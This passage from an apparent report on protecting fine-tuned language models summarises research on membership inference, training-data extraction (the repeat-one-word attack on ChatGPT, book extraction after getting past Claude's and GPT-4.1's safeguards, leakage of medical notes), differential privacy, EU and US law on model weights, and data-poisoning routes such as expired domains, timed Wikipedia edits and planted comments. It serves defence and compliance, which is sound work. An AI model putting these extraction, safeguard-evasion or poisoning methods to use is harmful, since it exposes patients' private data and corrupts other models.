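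LiRA did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers measured it by its AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random training example higher than a random example from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For models trained once on the usual amount of data for their size, the AUC never reached 0.7. More passes over the data made the attack stronger. The AUC for a small model was 0.62 when it was trained once on its full dataset and 0.74 when it was trained twice on half the data. This matters for the hospital group because organisations that fine-tune on a few thousand documents commonly go through them several times.

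Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that such proof requires a known false-positive rate. To measure that rate, an investigator would have to know how the model would behave if it had never seen the data, and outsiders can't retrain a large model to find out. Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as sound: extraction, watermarks in the data, and membership tests on marker texts that the owner planted in advance.

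Large models can retain training data even when membership inference works poorly on them. If a model outputs a long, distinctive passage of someone's text, that is reason enough to suspect it trained on that text, without a statistical test of its confidence. Membership inference and extraction also seem to identify different examples, so a developer has to test for both. Of the 1,000 examples that LiRA rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. Yet Hayes and colleagues could not realistically extract any of them, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

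### Extraction from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues looked for memorised text in GPT-2 by generating 600,000 samples and picking out those to which the model gave a suspiciously high probability. Probability alone was a poor guide because GPT-2 also gave high probabilities to text such as one phrase repeated over and over. They therefore compared each sample's probability with a second measure, such as how much a file-compression program could shrink the text. Samples that had a high probability but did not compress well were more likely to be memorised.

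The researchers selected 1,800 GPT-2 outputs that might have been memorised and checked them through web searches, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. Of these, 604 were memorised. Excluding news stories, 46 of the memorised outputs contained people's names, and 16 contained private individuals' contact details. The researchers chose GPT-2 because its training data was already public, though some of that data had since disappeared from its original web page.

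Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that personal data could be recovered from the model behind ChatGPT. When prompted normally, the model almost never produced training text. But when the researchers asked it to repeat a single word forever, it eventually began to output other text, some of it copied from its training data. They confirmed copies by searching nine terabytes of web text for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked for personal data, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses. The method did not work on the other commercial models they tried. They told OpenAI about the problem and waited 90 days before publishing.

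### Whole books from more recent models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to recover books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers had to get past the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini, 70.3% from Grok and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between runs, so the figures can't be used to rank the four companies. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less.

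Newer models have replaced all four. Unlike a patient's letter, a famous novel is also copied and quoted all over the web. These results show how much a large model can store, but not that it has stored any particular private document.

Extraction results can also mislead if the recovered text is short. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 2 the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. It completed the next ten tokens exactly in 7.5% of cases. For 5,000 similar passages written after its training ended, the rate was about 1.8%, so good guessing could explain roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50-token completions, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the second figure turned out to be text the model had trained on.

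The same researchers then tested entire books. They measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, gave to each passage of a book in its training data, and used a newer book by the same author for comparison. By this test, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, and almost none of a third novel, *Killer Instinct*.

An attacker cannot always extract text that a model has memorised. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some passages had a probability of about 10^-21, which is far higher than chance or general skill would explain. Even so, an attacker sending a thousand queries a second would need several times the age of the universe to see them. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text extractable only if it is both memorised and obtainable with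 a realistic number of queries.

### Medical notes

The experiment closest to the hospital group's situation is by Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors. They made three training passes over the notes, which still contained names.

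The researchers then acted as attackers with different amounts of knowledge. One knew only what an acquaintance might, such as a patient's age, sex and occupation. Another knew what an appointment reminder contains: the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the visit, the doctor and the practice. The best-informed attacker also had part of the patient's latest note. In each case, the researchers asked the model to write a note for that patient and checked the output for sequences of 30 tokens or more that matched the patient's real notes.

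With the acquaintance's knowledge, 4.8% of the generated text matched, and with part of a note, 85.6% did. With the appointment details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one matching passage. These notes drew on an average of 2.8 different visits, so details of a single appointment could reveal text from years of someone's history.

The model also disclosed diagnoses. When prompted with what an acquaintance would know, it distinguished patients with a sensitive condition from those without little better than chance (AUC 0.53). With the appointment details, it averaged 0.74, reaching 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. To check whether the model was just inferring the conditions from age and sex, the researchers ran the same test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. Scores for those patients were 0.32 lower for HIV and 0.29 lower for abortion, which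 is strong evidence that the information came from the training notes.

Some of these numbers are easy to misread. Over a third of the matching text was standard wording such as "negative for chest pain", and 45% of the matching passages also appeared in other patients' notes. The diagnosis scores cover only outputs that mentioned the condition, which for HIV was about a third of outputs on average. When the model was given the appointment details, every output stating that a patient had HIV was correct, but nearly half of the patients in that test had HIV. Among patients in general, where HIV is less common, even a few false positives would make such outputs less reliable.

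The researchers chose patients who had at least one sensitive diagnosis, left their names in the training data and did not train the model further to act as a chatbot. A hospital that removes names before training should leak less. But the attack required no special skills or access to the weights, and many people could see an appointment reminder.

Jebreel and Sánchez, by contrast, found that fine-tuning an existing model makes membership inference harder, but their models learned to sort images and gave only a label with a confidence score. Ronaghi and colleagues' model learned to write notes, and the notes contained repeated text. A hospital shouldn't rely on Jebreel and Sánchez's finding if its own model generates text.

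### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only defence here that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

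Training involves randomness, so each possible outcome has a probability. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much that probability may differ with and without a given record, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases that break the limit. If both are 0, the record has no effect, and since that holds for every record, the model learns nothing from the data. At ε = 1, including the record can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times.

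In the earlier example, an attacker started with a 1% chance that a given person was in the data. Leaving δ aside, no attack on a model trained with ε = 1 could raise that above about 2.7%, however much computing power the attacker had. With ε = 8, the limit is about 97%. Real attacks may fall well short of that limit, but a developer who advertises differential privacy with a large ε is promising little protection.

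The usual method changes how training adjusts the weights. For each example, the computer calculates the adjustment that would reduce the error and shrinks it if it exceeds a fixed size. It then combines the adjustments for a batch of examples and adds random noise, which makes it hard to tell whether any one example contributed.

Differential privacy makes a model less accurate, because the noise also hides patterns that occur in only a few records, which for a hospital could be rare diseases. It also takes more computing. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it had trained from scratch with ε = 2. According to Google, the model was about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. That is a large loss of capability for a general-purpose model. A hospital can instead apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning,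 which protects its letters but not the data used to train the original model.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. The patients in the medical experiment had 14 notes each on average. If a hospital treats each note as a record and uses ε = 1, the guarantee for all 14 notes together weakens to ε = 14, which allows a factor of more than a million. The hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's notes as one record. Developers who train on web pages can't easily do the same, because a person's details may appear on many pages and nobody has recorded which ones.

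### Deduplication and data filtering

Repetition drives memorisation, so removing duplicates from the training data should help. It takes few resources and needn't make the model less accurate. But the usual method removes only identical whole documents, and the evidence for that is disappointing. Nasr and colleagues compared models from the open Pythia family, in two sizes, trained on either the original data or deduplicated data. They estimated how many distinct 50-token passages an attacker could extract from each. Deduplication reduced the number by about 5% in the smaller model, from 4.4 million to 4.1 million, and made almost no difference in the larger one.

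Removing identical documents does not remove passages that repeat across different documents or within a single one. GPT-2's developers had also removed duplicate documents, but the page that listed the same links over and over remained. A hospital would need to look for paragraphs that doctors copied from one note to the next. Even then, a passage that occurs only once might still be recovered from the model.

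The most direct defence is to filter out sensitive information before training, because a model can't memorise what it never received. The Swiss hospital that fine-tuned Mixtral on its own notes first replaced patients' identifying details, so an attacker who types in a patient's name should have much more trouble finding that person's history. But Carlini and colleagues warn that "some private data will always slip through". A note that mentions a patient's unusual job, small town and three adopted children may identify that patient without a name. Filtering out all such details would remove much of what makes the notes useful.

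A hospital should probably combine these methods. Filtering and deduplication take little effort, and differential privacy can limit the damage from whatever they miss. The hospital can then attack its own model before releasing it, as the medical researchers did, using patients outside the training data as a comparison.

### Why an output filter does not protect the weights

An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answers before users see them. It might block anything that looks like a phone number, or any long passage that matches the training data. It helps against ordinary users and careless questions. A developer can add it to a finished model without retraining.

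The filter changes only what users see, and the memorised text stays in the weights. Memorised text also stays in the weights when a chatbot is trained to decline certain requests, as a comparison by Nasr and colleagues shows. They gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages that they had already extracted from it, and it completed only 3.5% correctly. A closely related OpenAI model that had not been trained to hold conversations completed 75%. Someone who tested only the chatbot would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

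Someone who holds the weights can remove the filter as easily as the model's built-in safeguards. They can also query the model as much and as fast as their computers allow, and the developer has no log of those queries to check.

An attacker who holds the weights can also compute the exact probability the model assigns to any text, without waiting for the model to produce it. They could, for example, compare the probability of a sentence saying that a named patient has HIV with that of a sentence saying the patient doesn't. The answer could be wrong, since the model might be relying on general patterns. But memorised text can still affect the comparison even if it is too improbable to appear in a chat window, and an output filter wouldn't detect the attempt. Only defences that changed what the model learned still work against this attack.

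## When does privacy law's duty of security cover the model itself?

In the European Union, privacy law's duty of security covers a model's weights if someone could realistically extract personal data about people in the training data from them. To fall outside the duty, the holder has to show that nobody could realistically do so. Even a model that holds no such data needs protection when it is part of a system that handles personal data, as the hospital group's drafting tool does. American law has no single rule, so the answer depends on who holds the model and where its training data came from.

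### What Article 32 protects

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires controllers and processors to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. When choosing measures, an organisation takes account of the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and how likely and severe the harm to people would be. The article's examples include encryption, regular testing and the ability to restore data after an incident.

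The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a successful attack does not by itself prove a breach of Article 32. The case arose after hackers published the Bulgarian tax agency's data about millions of people. But the Court also held that the controller must prove its security measures were appropriate.

The hospital group's patient letters are plainly personal data, so Article 32 covers the drive that stores them, the machines that train on them and the backups of both. The finished weights are harder to classify. Storage counts as processing under the GDPR, so if the weights contain personal data, the security duty starts when the hospital saves the file and ends when it deletes the last copy. The hospital would also need a legal basis for keeping the file, and patients could ask what it holds about them or demand that it erase their data. This is one reason lawyers have argued for years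 about whether weights contain personal data.

### The dispute over weights

Veale, Binns and Edwards argued in *Algorithms that remember* (2018) that some models may be personal data, citing model inversion and membership inference as evidence. They imagined an organisation that receives a model and already knows something about some of the people in its training data. If the organisation can use the model to learn more about those people, the model resembles pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The GDPR treats pseudonymised data as personal because extra information can link it back to individuals.

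Leiser and Dechesne, of Leiden University, replied in *Governing machine-learning models* (2020). They objected to a trend towards treating everything connected with data as personal data, and argued that existing data protection rules and other areas of law could govern models without a wider definition. Their worry is reasonable, because few statistics would fall outside the GDPR if a file were personal data whenever a skilled analyst could learn something about someone from it. But their solution leaves a gap in security, because rules on collecting training data and on using a model's answers do little to protect the model file while it is stored on a server.

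In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority went further and argued that large language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens, often fragments of words, and produces numbers that describe how tokens relate to each other across the whole dataset. According to the authority, neither the tokens nor the numbers point to an individual the way a customer number does. It knew that attacks could sometimes recover training data, but didn't think this made the stored model personal data, partly because an attack may take disproportionate effort. It still applied the GDPR to the training and to any personal data that users type in or receive.

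Hamburg's argument is weakest where it infers that a model holds no personal data because none of its parts does. A sentence can identify a patient even though no single letter in it does. It is also hard to explain how phone numbers and doctors' notes could be extracted from models if the weights stored nothing about anyone. Hamburg's view is more convincing when applied to most people in a web-sized dataset, because nobody has managed to recover anything about them.

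The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed the dispute in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that authorities must assess each one. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. This is close to what Veale and colleagues had argued. The opinion guides national authorities but does not bind the courts.

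### The two-part test

A model designed to provide personal data from its training set does not count as anonymous, and no testing is needed to establish this. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate that person's voice.

Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in that data, the likelihood of someone obtaining personal data from the model is insignificant. This applies both to extracting the data directly, including by statistical inference, and to obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Both likelihoods depend on the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else. Relevant factors include the cost and time involved, the technology available, what else the attacker might know, and the setting in which the model runs.

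An insignificant likelihood need not be zero, but the EDPB gives no figure. A developer that recovers one patient's details in 100,000 attempts therefore has no EDPB threshold to compare that rate with. It could reasonably ask what those attempts cost and whether an attacker could recognise the one correct result.

An output filter can reduce only the likelihood of obtaining data through queries, but the EDPB also tells authorities to consider direct access to the model.

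If a model has memorised even one patient's data, the GDPR may apply to the whole weights file. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If some records remain personal and the holder can't treat them separately, the whole dataset counts as personal data. Weights are an extreme case because nobody can separate one patient's traces from the rest of the file and secure only those.

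The draft guidelines also help distinguish a model that has stored a fact about someone from one that has inferred it. A model that has learned that people who take a certain drug usually have HIV can infer the diagnosis of a patient who takes it, even if that patient's records were not in the training data. Suppose one model is trained on a full dataset and another on the same dataset without one patient's records. If an attacker can infer that patient's diagnosis equally well from both models, the inference rests on general knowledge. If the attack works only on the first model, it relies on the patient's own records. Ronaghi and colleagues made a similar comparison with patients outside the training data.

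### What the holder has to prove

The EDPB expects models to be tested against the main known attacks, including membership inference, model inversion and attempts to make the model repeat its training data. Passing these tests shows only that the model resists the attacks the holder tried. Authorities should therefore consider how many tests the holder ran, how often and how well, as well as whether the model passed.

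Authorities should also look at the records. Ideally, these identify the attackers the developer considered, the measures it took for each source of data, the ratio of training data to parameters, who tested the model and what they found. If an authority cannot confirm from the records that the measures worked, it can find that the controller has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A company that only asserts that its model is anonymous is therefore unlikely to persuade the authority.

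The amount of testing a model needs depends partly on who can reach it. Anyone can attack a public model, using methods its developer may not know. An authority may accept less testing for an internal model, which normally only employees can reach. The EDPB still tells authorities to consider unintended disclosure and whether unauthorised outsiders could realistically gain access.

### When anonymity depends on a lock

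Access control can therefore be part of the case for anonymity. Suppose the hospital gives some of its letters, with the names removed, to an independent research institute, which fine-tunes a model on them. The model sometimes repeats that a patient is a retired lock-keeper with three adopted children. The institute's staff have never met the patients, so they don't recognise him from the description. His neighbours would recognise him, but they can't access the model. As long as that remains true, the institute may have a reasonable argument that the weights are anonymous.

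If a thief posts the weights online, the neighbours can query them too, and the argument that the weights are anonymous fails. The institute would therefore be exempt from Article 32 only while it protected the weights about as well as Article 32 would require. If it relaxed its security because the weights were anonymous, they might be stolen and no longer be anonymous.

The EDPB supports most of this reasoning, although it does not apply it to stolen weights. If data is adequately secured, only authorised people are reasonably likely to use access to it as a means of identifying someone. But access limits alone are not enough, and a security incident can require a new assessment if anonymity depended on keeping something secret. In one example, a media company wants to share data that only its own confidential records could link to individuals. Its network security is becoming outdated,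 and hackers have broken in before. The data would not be anonymous for hackers who could intercept it and steal the records, so the company upgrades its security before testing the data again.

Another example describes anonymity that is more likely to survive a leak. A research institute has excellent security but assumes that its table of medical data may leak anyway. It considers who would be likely to obtain the table and concludes that none of them would know which patients were in it. An organisation with a model could try to argue similarly by testing the weights as though a thief already had them. If the weights pass, they should still count as anonymous after a theft.

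The hospital group is in a weaker position than either institute because it has the original letters. If its staff can make the model repeat the lock-keeper's story, they can search the patient records and find his name. Securing the server against outsiders does not help, because the hospital's own staff have access. Arguing that the staff have no reason to try is not much use either, because the EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation. The hospital would be safer assuming that the weights are personal data if anyone can extract patients' details from them.

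If the weights are personal data for the hospital, a cloud company that stores them on the hospital's behalf is a processor, and Article 32 applies to it directly, even if the company sees only numbers. This is because, when one organisation handles data for another, the EDPB judges whether the data is personal from the perspective of the organisation giving the instructions.

### The Court's ruling in EDPS v SRB

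On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks in the EU, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had been assessing whether these people would have been better off in ordinary insolvency proceedings (Chiara, 2025). The comments carried codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to the authors.

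The Court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who receives it. The answer depends on whether the recipient has realistic means of identifying the people concerned. The SRB still had to tell the people who commented that Deloitte would receive their comments, because that duty arose when the SRB collected the comments, and it knew then who had written them.

Under the first part of the ruling, the weights in the lock-keeper example could be anonymous for the institute and personal data for whoever steals them. If each holder's position is separate, the institute could argue in its defence that the stolen copy is personal data only in the thief's hands, and that its own copy is as anonymous as before.

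The EDPB reads the case law more strictly. If an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who can identify the people in it, the data becomes personal for the sender as well. After a security incident, the affected organisation should work out what role it now has and whether it must report a breach. However, the Court developed the rule about senders in cases of deliberate disclosure and has yet to decide whether theft has the same effect.

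A holder cannot always ignore thieves just because theft is illegal. The Court has said that a means of identification does not count if a legal ban makes the likelihood of its use insignificant in practice. The EDPB therefore presumes that people obey the law, but drops the presumption if there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't, such as poor protection, weak enforcement or earlier break-ins at similar organisations. Hospitals are frequent targets of ransomware gangs, so a hospital could hardly rely on the presumption. A term of use that forbids extraction may support technical measures, but it carries less weight than a law because it is not a legal prohibition.

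The guidelines are a draft, and the public could comment until 30 October 2026. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), considers them stricter in several respects than the position many organisations have been following. The argument that theft can change a model's status would weaken if the final guidelines or a later judgment gave more weight to legal bans.

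### The definition of personal data, for now unchanged

Legislation could also change the answer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR. This bill was separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed Article 15 of the AI Act. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. A company with a vulnerable model could then have argued more easily that what a thief might do was irrelevant to its own duties.

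The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on a position on the bill. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation. A Council working paper describes a possible new Article 29a, which would make the current approach firmer by moving the test of "means reasonably likely to be used" from the GDPR's preamble into its binding text.

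The European Parliament must agree on a position before negotiations with the Council can begin. According to *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, talks in the Parliament have paused because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, is divided. Until a new law takes effect, organisations must use the current definition.

### How the CNIL decides a model's status

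The French authority, the CNIL, turned the EDPB's opinion into a procedure that developers can follow. The first step in its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) is to check whether the training data includes personal data. If it doesn't, the CNIL presumes that the model is anonymous. If it does, and the model's purpose is to give out information about the people in that data, the GDPR applies.

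Between these extremes, the developer looks for signs that the model may have memorised some of its training data. A single sign can be enough to require attack tests. The CNIL describes a model that predicts lung cancer risk from air pollution and patients' histories, trained on data that includes few people from some areas. An attacker might use the model's scores to learn whether one of those people had cancer, so the small number of people from those areas is enough to justify testing. The absence of such signs does not prove that a model is safe.

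For the hospital group, nearly every sign is present:

| Sign of possible memorisation | In the hospital's model | What could reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Precise or identifying details | Letters contain names, dates of birth and addresses unless software removes them | Replace details or make them less precise |
| Rare records | Some patients have unusual illnesses or family histories | Find these letters and leave them out |
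| Repetition | Doctors copy paragraphs from one letter to the next | Remove near-duplicates as well as exact ones |
| Many parameters for the amount of data | Billions of parameters, several thousand letters | Use a smaller model |
| Fine-tuning on personal data | This is the point of the project | Train with differential privacy |
| Output that resembles the training data | The tool writes the same kind of letter it learned from | Little, without changing what the tool does |
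| Successful attacks on comparable models | Ronaghi and colleagues recovered passages of doctors' notes | Try the same attack before release |

The hospital should therefore attack its own model. The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks and moving on to harder ones. In its example, which is almost the same as the hospital group's, a hospital fine-tunes a language model on pseudonymised medical reports to help doctors write new ones. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text used in the original training, but nothing from the medical reports.

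That hospital already knows that the GDPR applies to its model. It can stop testing, assume that an attacker could extract the medical reports just as easily, and protect the weights accordingly. Or it can try harder attacks to find out how exposed the reports are. Further testing costs more, but it may justify lighter safeguards, since leaking facts from public web pages would do less harm than leaking diagnoses. For a small hospital, stopping early and protecting the weights well could easily be cheaper than hiring people who know how to attack the model.

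### Putting a model inside a secure system

If the model fails, its provider can still build a system around it from which nobody can extract the data. The CNIL accepts that use of such a system may fall outside the GDPR with respect to the data in the model. Users, even malicious ones, must be unable to reach the weights or recover them through the system. The provider can also restrict access, alter the model's outputs, encrypt the weights and log their use. Attack tests are compulsory for such a system, whereas for a model on its own they are necessary only in most cases.

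This arrangement is most useful to organisations that rent a model. The Dutch hospital that drafts summaries through Epic's software never holds the weights, so it could rely on its supplier's tests, provided it can see enough of them. For this reason, the CNIL recommends that suppliers publish or share the evidence. An organisation that runs the model on its own machines benefits less, because it must protect the weights on its disks even if the doctors who use the model cannot reach anyone's data.

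A finding of anonymity can also become outdated as extraction techniques improve, so the CNIL recommends that providers regularly recheck their analysis as part of the duty of security. The draft guidelines make a similar point about AI agents, which will probably reduce the time and cost of identifying people. A provider that tested carefully and kept good records may not be at fault if an unforeseeable new attack later succeeds. It still has to fix the vulnerability, find out whether anyone exploited it, and consider whether it must report a breach.

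### Which security measures come first

Once Article 32 applies to the weights, the hospital has to decide how much protection is appropriate. The CNIL says in its security guidance of January 2026 that backups, interfaces and communications are the most likely targets. It gives no figures, but the view is plausible, because a thief who steals a backup of the patient letters gets them complete and would have to work to extract fragments from the weights.

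The hospital should therefore begin by encrypting its backups and connections, and by limiting and logging access to the letters. The CNIL also suggests encrypting sensitive datasets separately from the rest of the system, using invented data for tests that do not need real patient data, and planning how to respond to an incident. None of these measures is compulsory in itself, but the controller must choose measures that fit its own risks and be able to defend the choice.

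Protecting the weights need not be expensive. If the hospital used QLoRA, it could treat the small file of additional weights as a patient record by encrypting it, restricting who can copy it, including it in the list of things to delete and keeping it off public model-sharing sites. The CNIL warns that publishing a model openly makes attacks on its memorised data more likely, and that developers should take this into account in advance. After publication, developers can no longer rely on access controls to support a claim that the model is anonymous.

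Security priorities change when an organisation deletes its training data but keeps the model. A contractor might fine-tune a model for the hospital, erase the letters as promised and keep a copy of the weights for maintenance. Someone could then recover patients' details from the contractor's systems only through those weights, so better protection for its other backups would not help.

### California

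California law is more direct than EU law on whether a model can hold personal information. The California Consumer Privacy Act requires businesses to use reasonable security procedures appropriate to the nature of the personal information they collect. A 2024 amendment, in force since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as AI systems that are "capable of outputting personal information".

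The amendment sets no threshold like the EDPB's insignificant likelihood. Read literally, it covers a system that would output one memorised phone number in a million attempts. A court might well interpret "capable" more realistically, but a business would be unwise to rely on that. The Californian rule is narrower than the European one in another respect, because the Act generally excludes publicly available information. The rule therefore matters less for data a model memorised from the open web than for data a shop's model memorised from customer complaints.

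People whose information leaks can sue for fixed damages without proving a loss, but only for certain kinds of unencrypted information, such as a name together with a social security number or medical details. That list comes from a different statute, which the amendment did not change. Someone whose details were in a stolen model would probably have to show that the thief could extract that kind of information from it.

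California's privacy agency has also adopted cybersecurity audit rules, which took effect in January 2026. They apply to businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. They also apply to businesses with revenue above roughly $26 million that handle the personal information of at least 250,000 people or households, or sensitive information about at least 50,000 people. Businesses with revenue above $100 million must complete their first audit report by April 2028 and the smallest businesses by April 2030, with annual audits after that.

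The auditor may be an employee but must be independent of the people who run the security programme. The audit covers the protection of personal information in general, including encryption, access rights, the inventory of systems and data, and the oversight of suppliers. But combined with the 2024 amendment, the rules give an auditor good reason to ask where a business keeps a model trained on customer records and who can copy it.

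Most of this would not apply to the hospital group if it operated in California, because the Act excludes non-profit organisations and medical information that health privacy laws already cover.

### Federal law in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no general privacy statute to enforce, but federal law lets it act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that promises strong security and fails to provide it deceives its customers. Even without such a promise, weak security can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. In a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC could use this power against companies with poor cybersecurity.

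This approach avoids the argument about whether weights are personal data. The FTC would need to show that careless handling of the model was likely to hurt people, for example because a thief could use it to learn their diagnoses. But the standard is vague. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order demanded a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do. The FTC also generally has no power over non-profit organisations, which include many American hospitals.

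Those hospitals are subject to the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The rule covers electronic health information about identifiable patients that a healthcare provider, an insurer or one of their contractors creates, receives, maintains or transmits. These organisations must analyse the risks to the information's confidentiality, integrity and availability and adopt reasonable safeguards. If an attacker can recover patients' details from a model, the hospital is presumably maintaining that information in the weights. The US health department took this view in January 2025, when it proposed stricter security requirements and explained that the law protects patient information in AI training data and prediction models. Until stricter requirements take effect, the existing rule still applies, and a hospital with a fine-tuned model should include the weights in its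 risk analysis.

HIPAA, unlike the GDPR, gives a hospital two ways to stop its letters from counting as protected information. It can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, addresses and all dates more precise than a year, provided it does not actually know that what remains could identify someone. Or it can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. A model trained on such letters would presumably also fall outside the rule.

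The American test therefore applies to the data before training, while the European one applies to the model afterwards. The American test is much easier to apply, because a hospital can check a list of identifiers without knowing how to attack a model. But a model that leaks its training data can also pass it more easily. If the hospital removes the lock-keeper's town from his story, the story contains none of the 18 identifiers, yet his neighbours would still recognise him.

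### If the model is anonymous

When a model passes the European anonymity test, the GDPR still covers the training data for as long as anyone keeps it. It also covers the work of making the model anonymous, which needs a legal basis like any other use of personal data. The EDPB expects organisations to tell people that they are doing this work and to keep the records afterwards. Duties outside privacy law, such as the AI Act's security requirements and the terms of the hospital's licence for the base model, don't depend on whether the weights are anonymous.

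Personal data also enters the system when people use it. A doctor who asks for a discharge letter sends the model a patient's diagnoses, medicines and test results. The EDPB confirms that the GDPR applies to personal data that an organisation collects while running an anonymous model. Under Article 32, the organisation must protect the prompts, drafts and logs.

That protection extends to the model because Article 32 requires organisations to keep the systems that process personal data intact and reliable as well as confidential. Altered weights could put dangerous errors in patients' records even if no patient's details leaked. The hospital must therefore protect anonymous weights from tampering, though it does not need to keep them secret to protect privacy.

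## How can training data be corrupted, and what stops it?

An attacker can corrupt training data by posting text where a developer will collect it, altering a dataset, or taking a job labelling examples. In experiments, a few hundred planted documents gave a model a simple backdoor. Good records of where data came from and who changed it stop many of these attacks, but no known test can prove that a finished model is clean. Article 15 of the AI Act lists data poisoning among the dangers to guard against but doesn't specify how to do so.

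### Where poisoned data gets in

| Source of the data | Who could corrupt it | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who can post a comment, edit an online encyclopedia or buy an abandoned domain | The attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will collect and keep |
| Bought or downloaded datasets | The supplier, or someone who changes the files later | Choosing suppliers carefully and checking files for changes |
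| Annotators, who label examples or write model answers | A dishonest contractor | Giving the same item to several people |
| User feedback | Any user, or one person with many accounts | The developer decides which feedback to train on |
| Fine-tuning sets | Staff, or an intruder using their accounts | Few people have access, though each example has more influence |

The hospital group's patient letters expose it directly to the last of these risks. It also inherits any problems from when the developer of its base model collected text from the web.

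Poisoning training data collected from the web became a practical concern in 2023, when Nicholas Carlini and other researchers published *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, so anyone who buys those domains controls what later developers download from them. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, estimates that buying enough domains to poison a dataset costs about $1,000 for many datasets and $60 for some.

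The researchers also found a weakness in Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. Someone who edits a page just before it is copied can get false text into the copy before volunteers correct the page. The researchers estimate that an attacker could have altered up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. These figures measure how much data an attacker could reach, not what a model would learn from it.

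Attackers can also plant text in website comment sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They scanned about 180,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in the archived copies with their own text. Then they ran the pages through the software used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The software extracted 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through its filters. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimate that planted comments would reach the training set from about 0.13% of all pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3.

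The true figure could be lower, because live sites may block automated comments. It could also differ for other developers, whose filters may be stricter or looser. The same analysis found that online advertisements were useless to an attacker, because their text doesn't appear in the version of the page that Common Crawl stores.

### False information and hidden triggers

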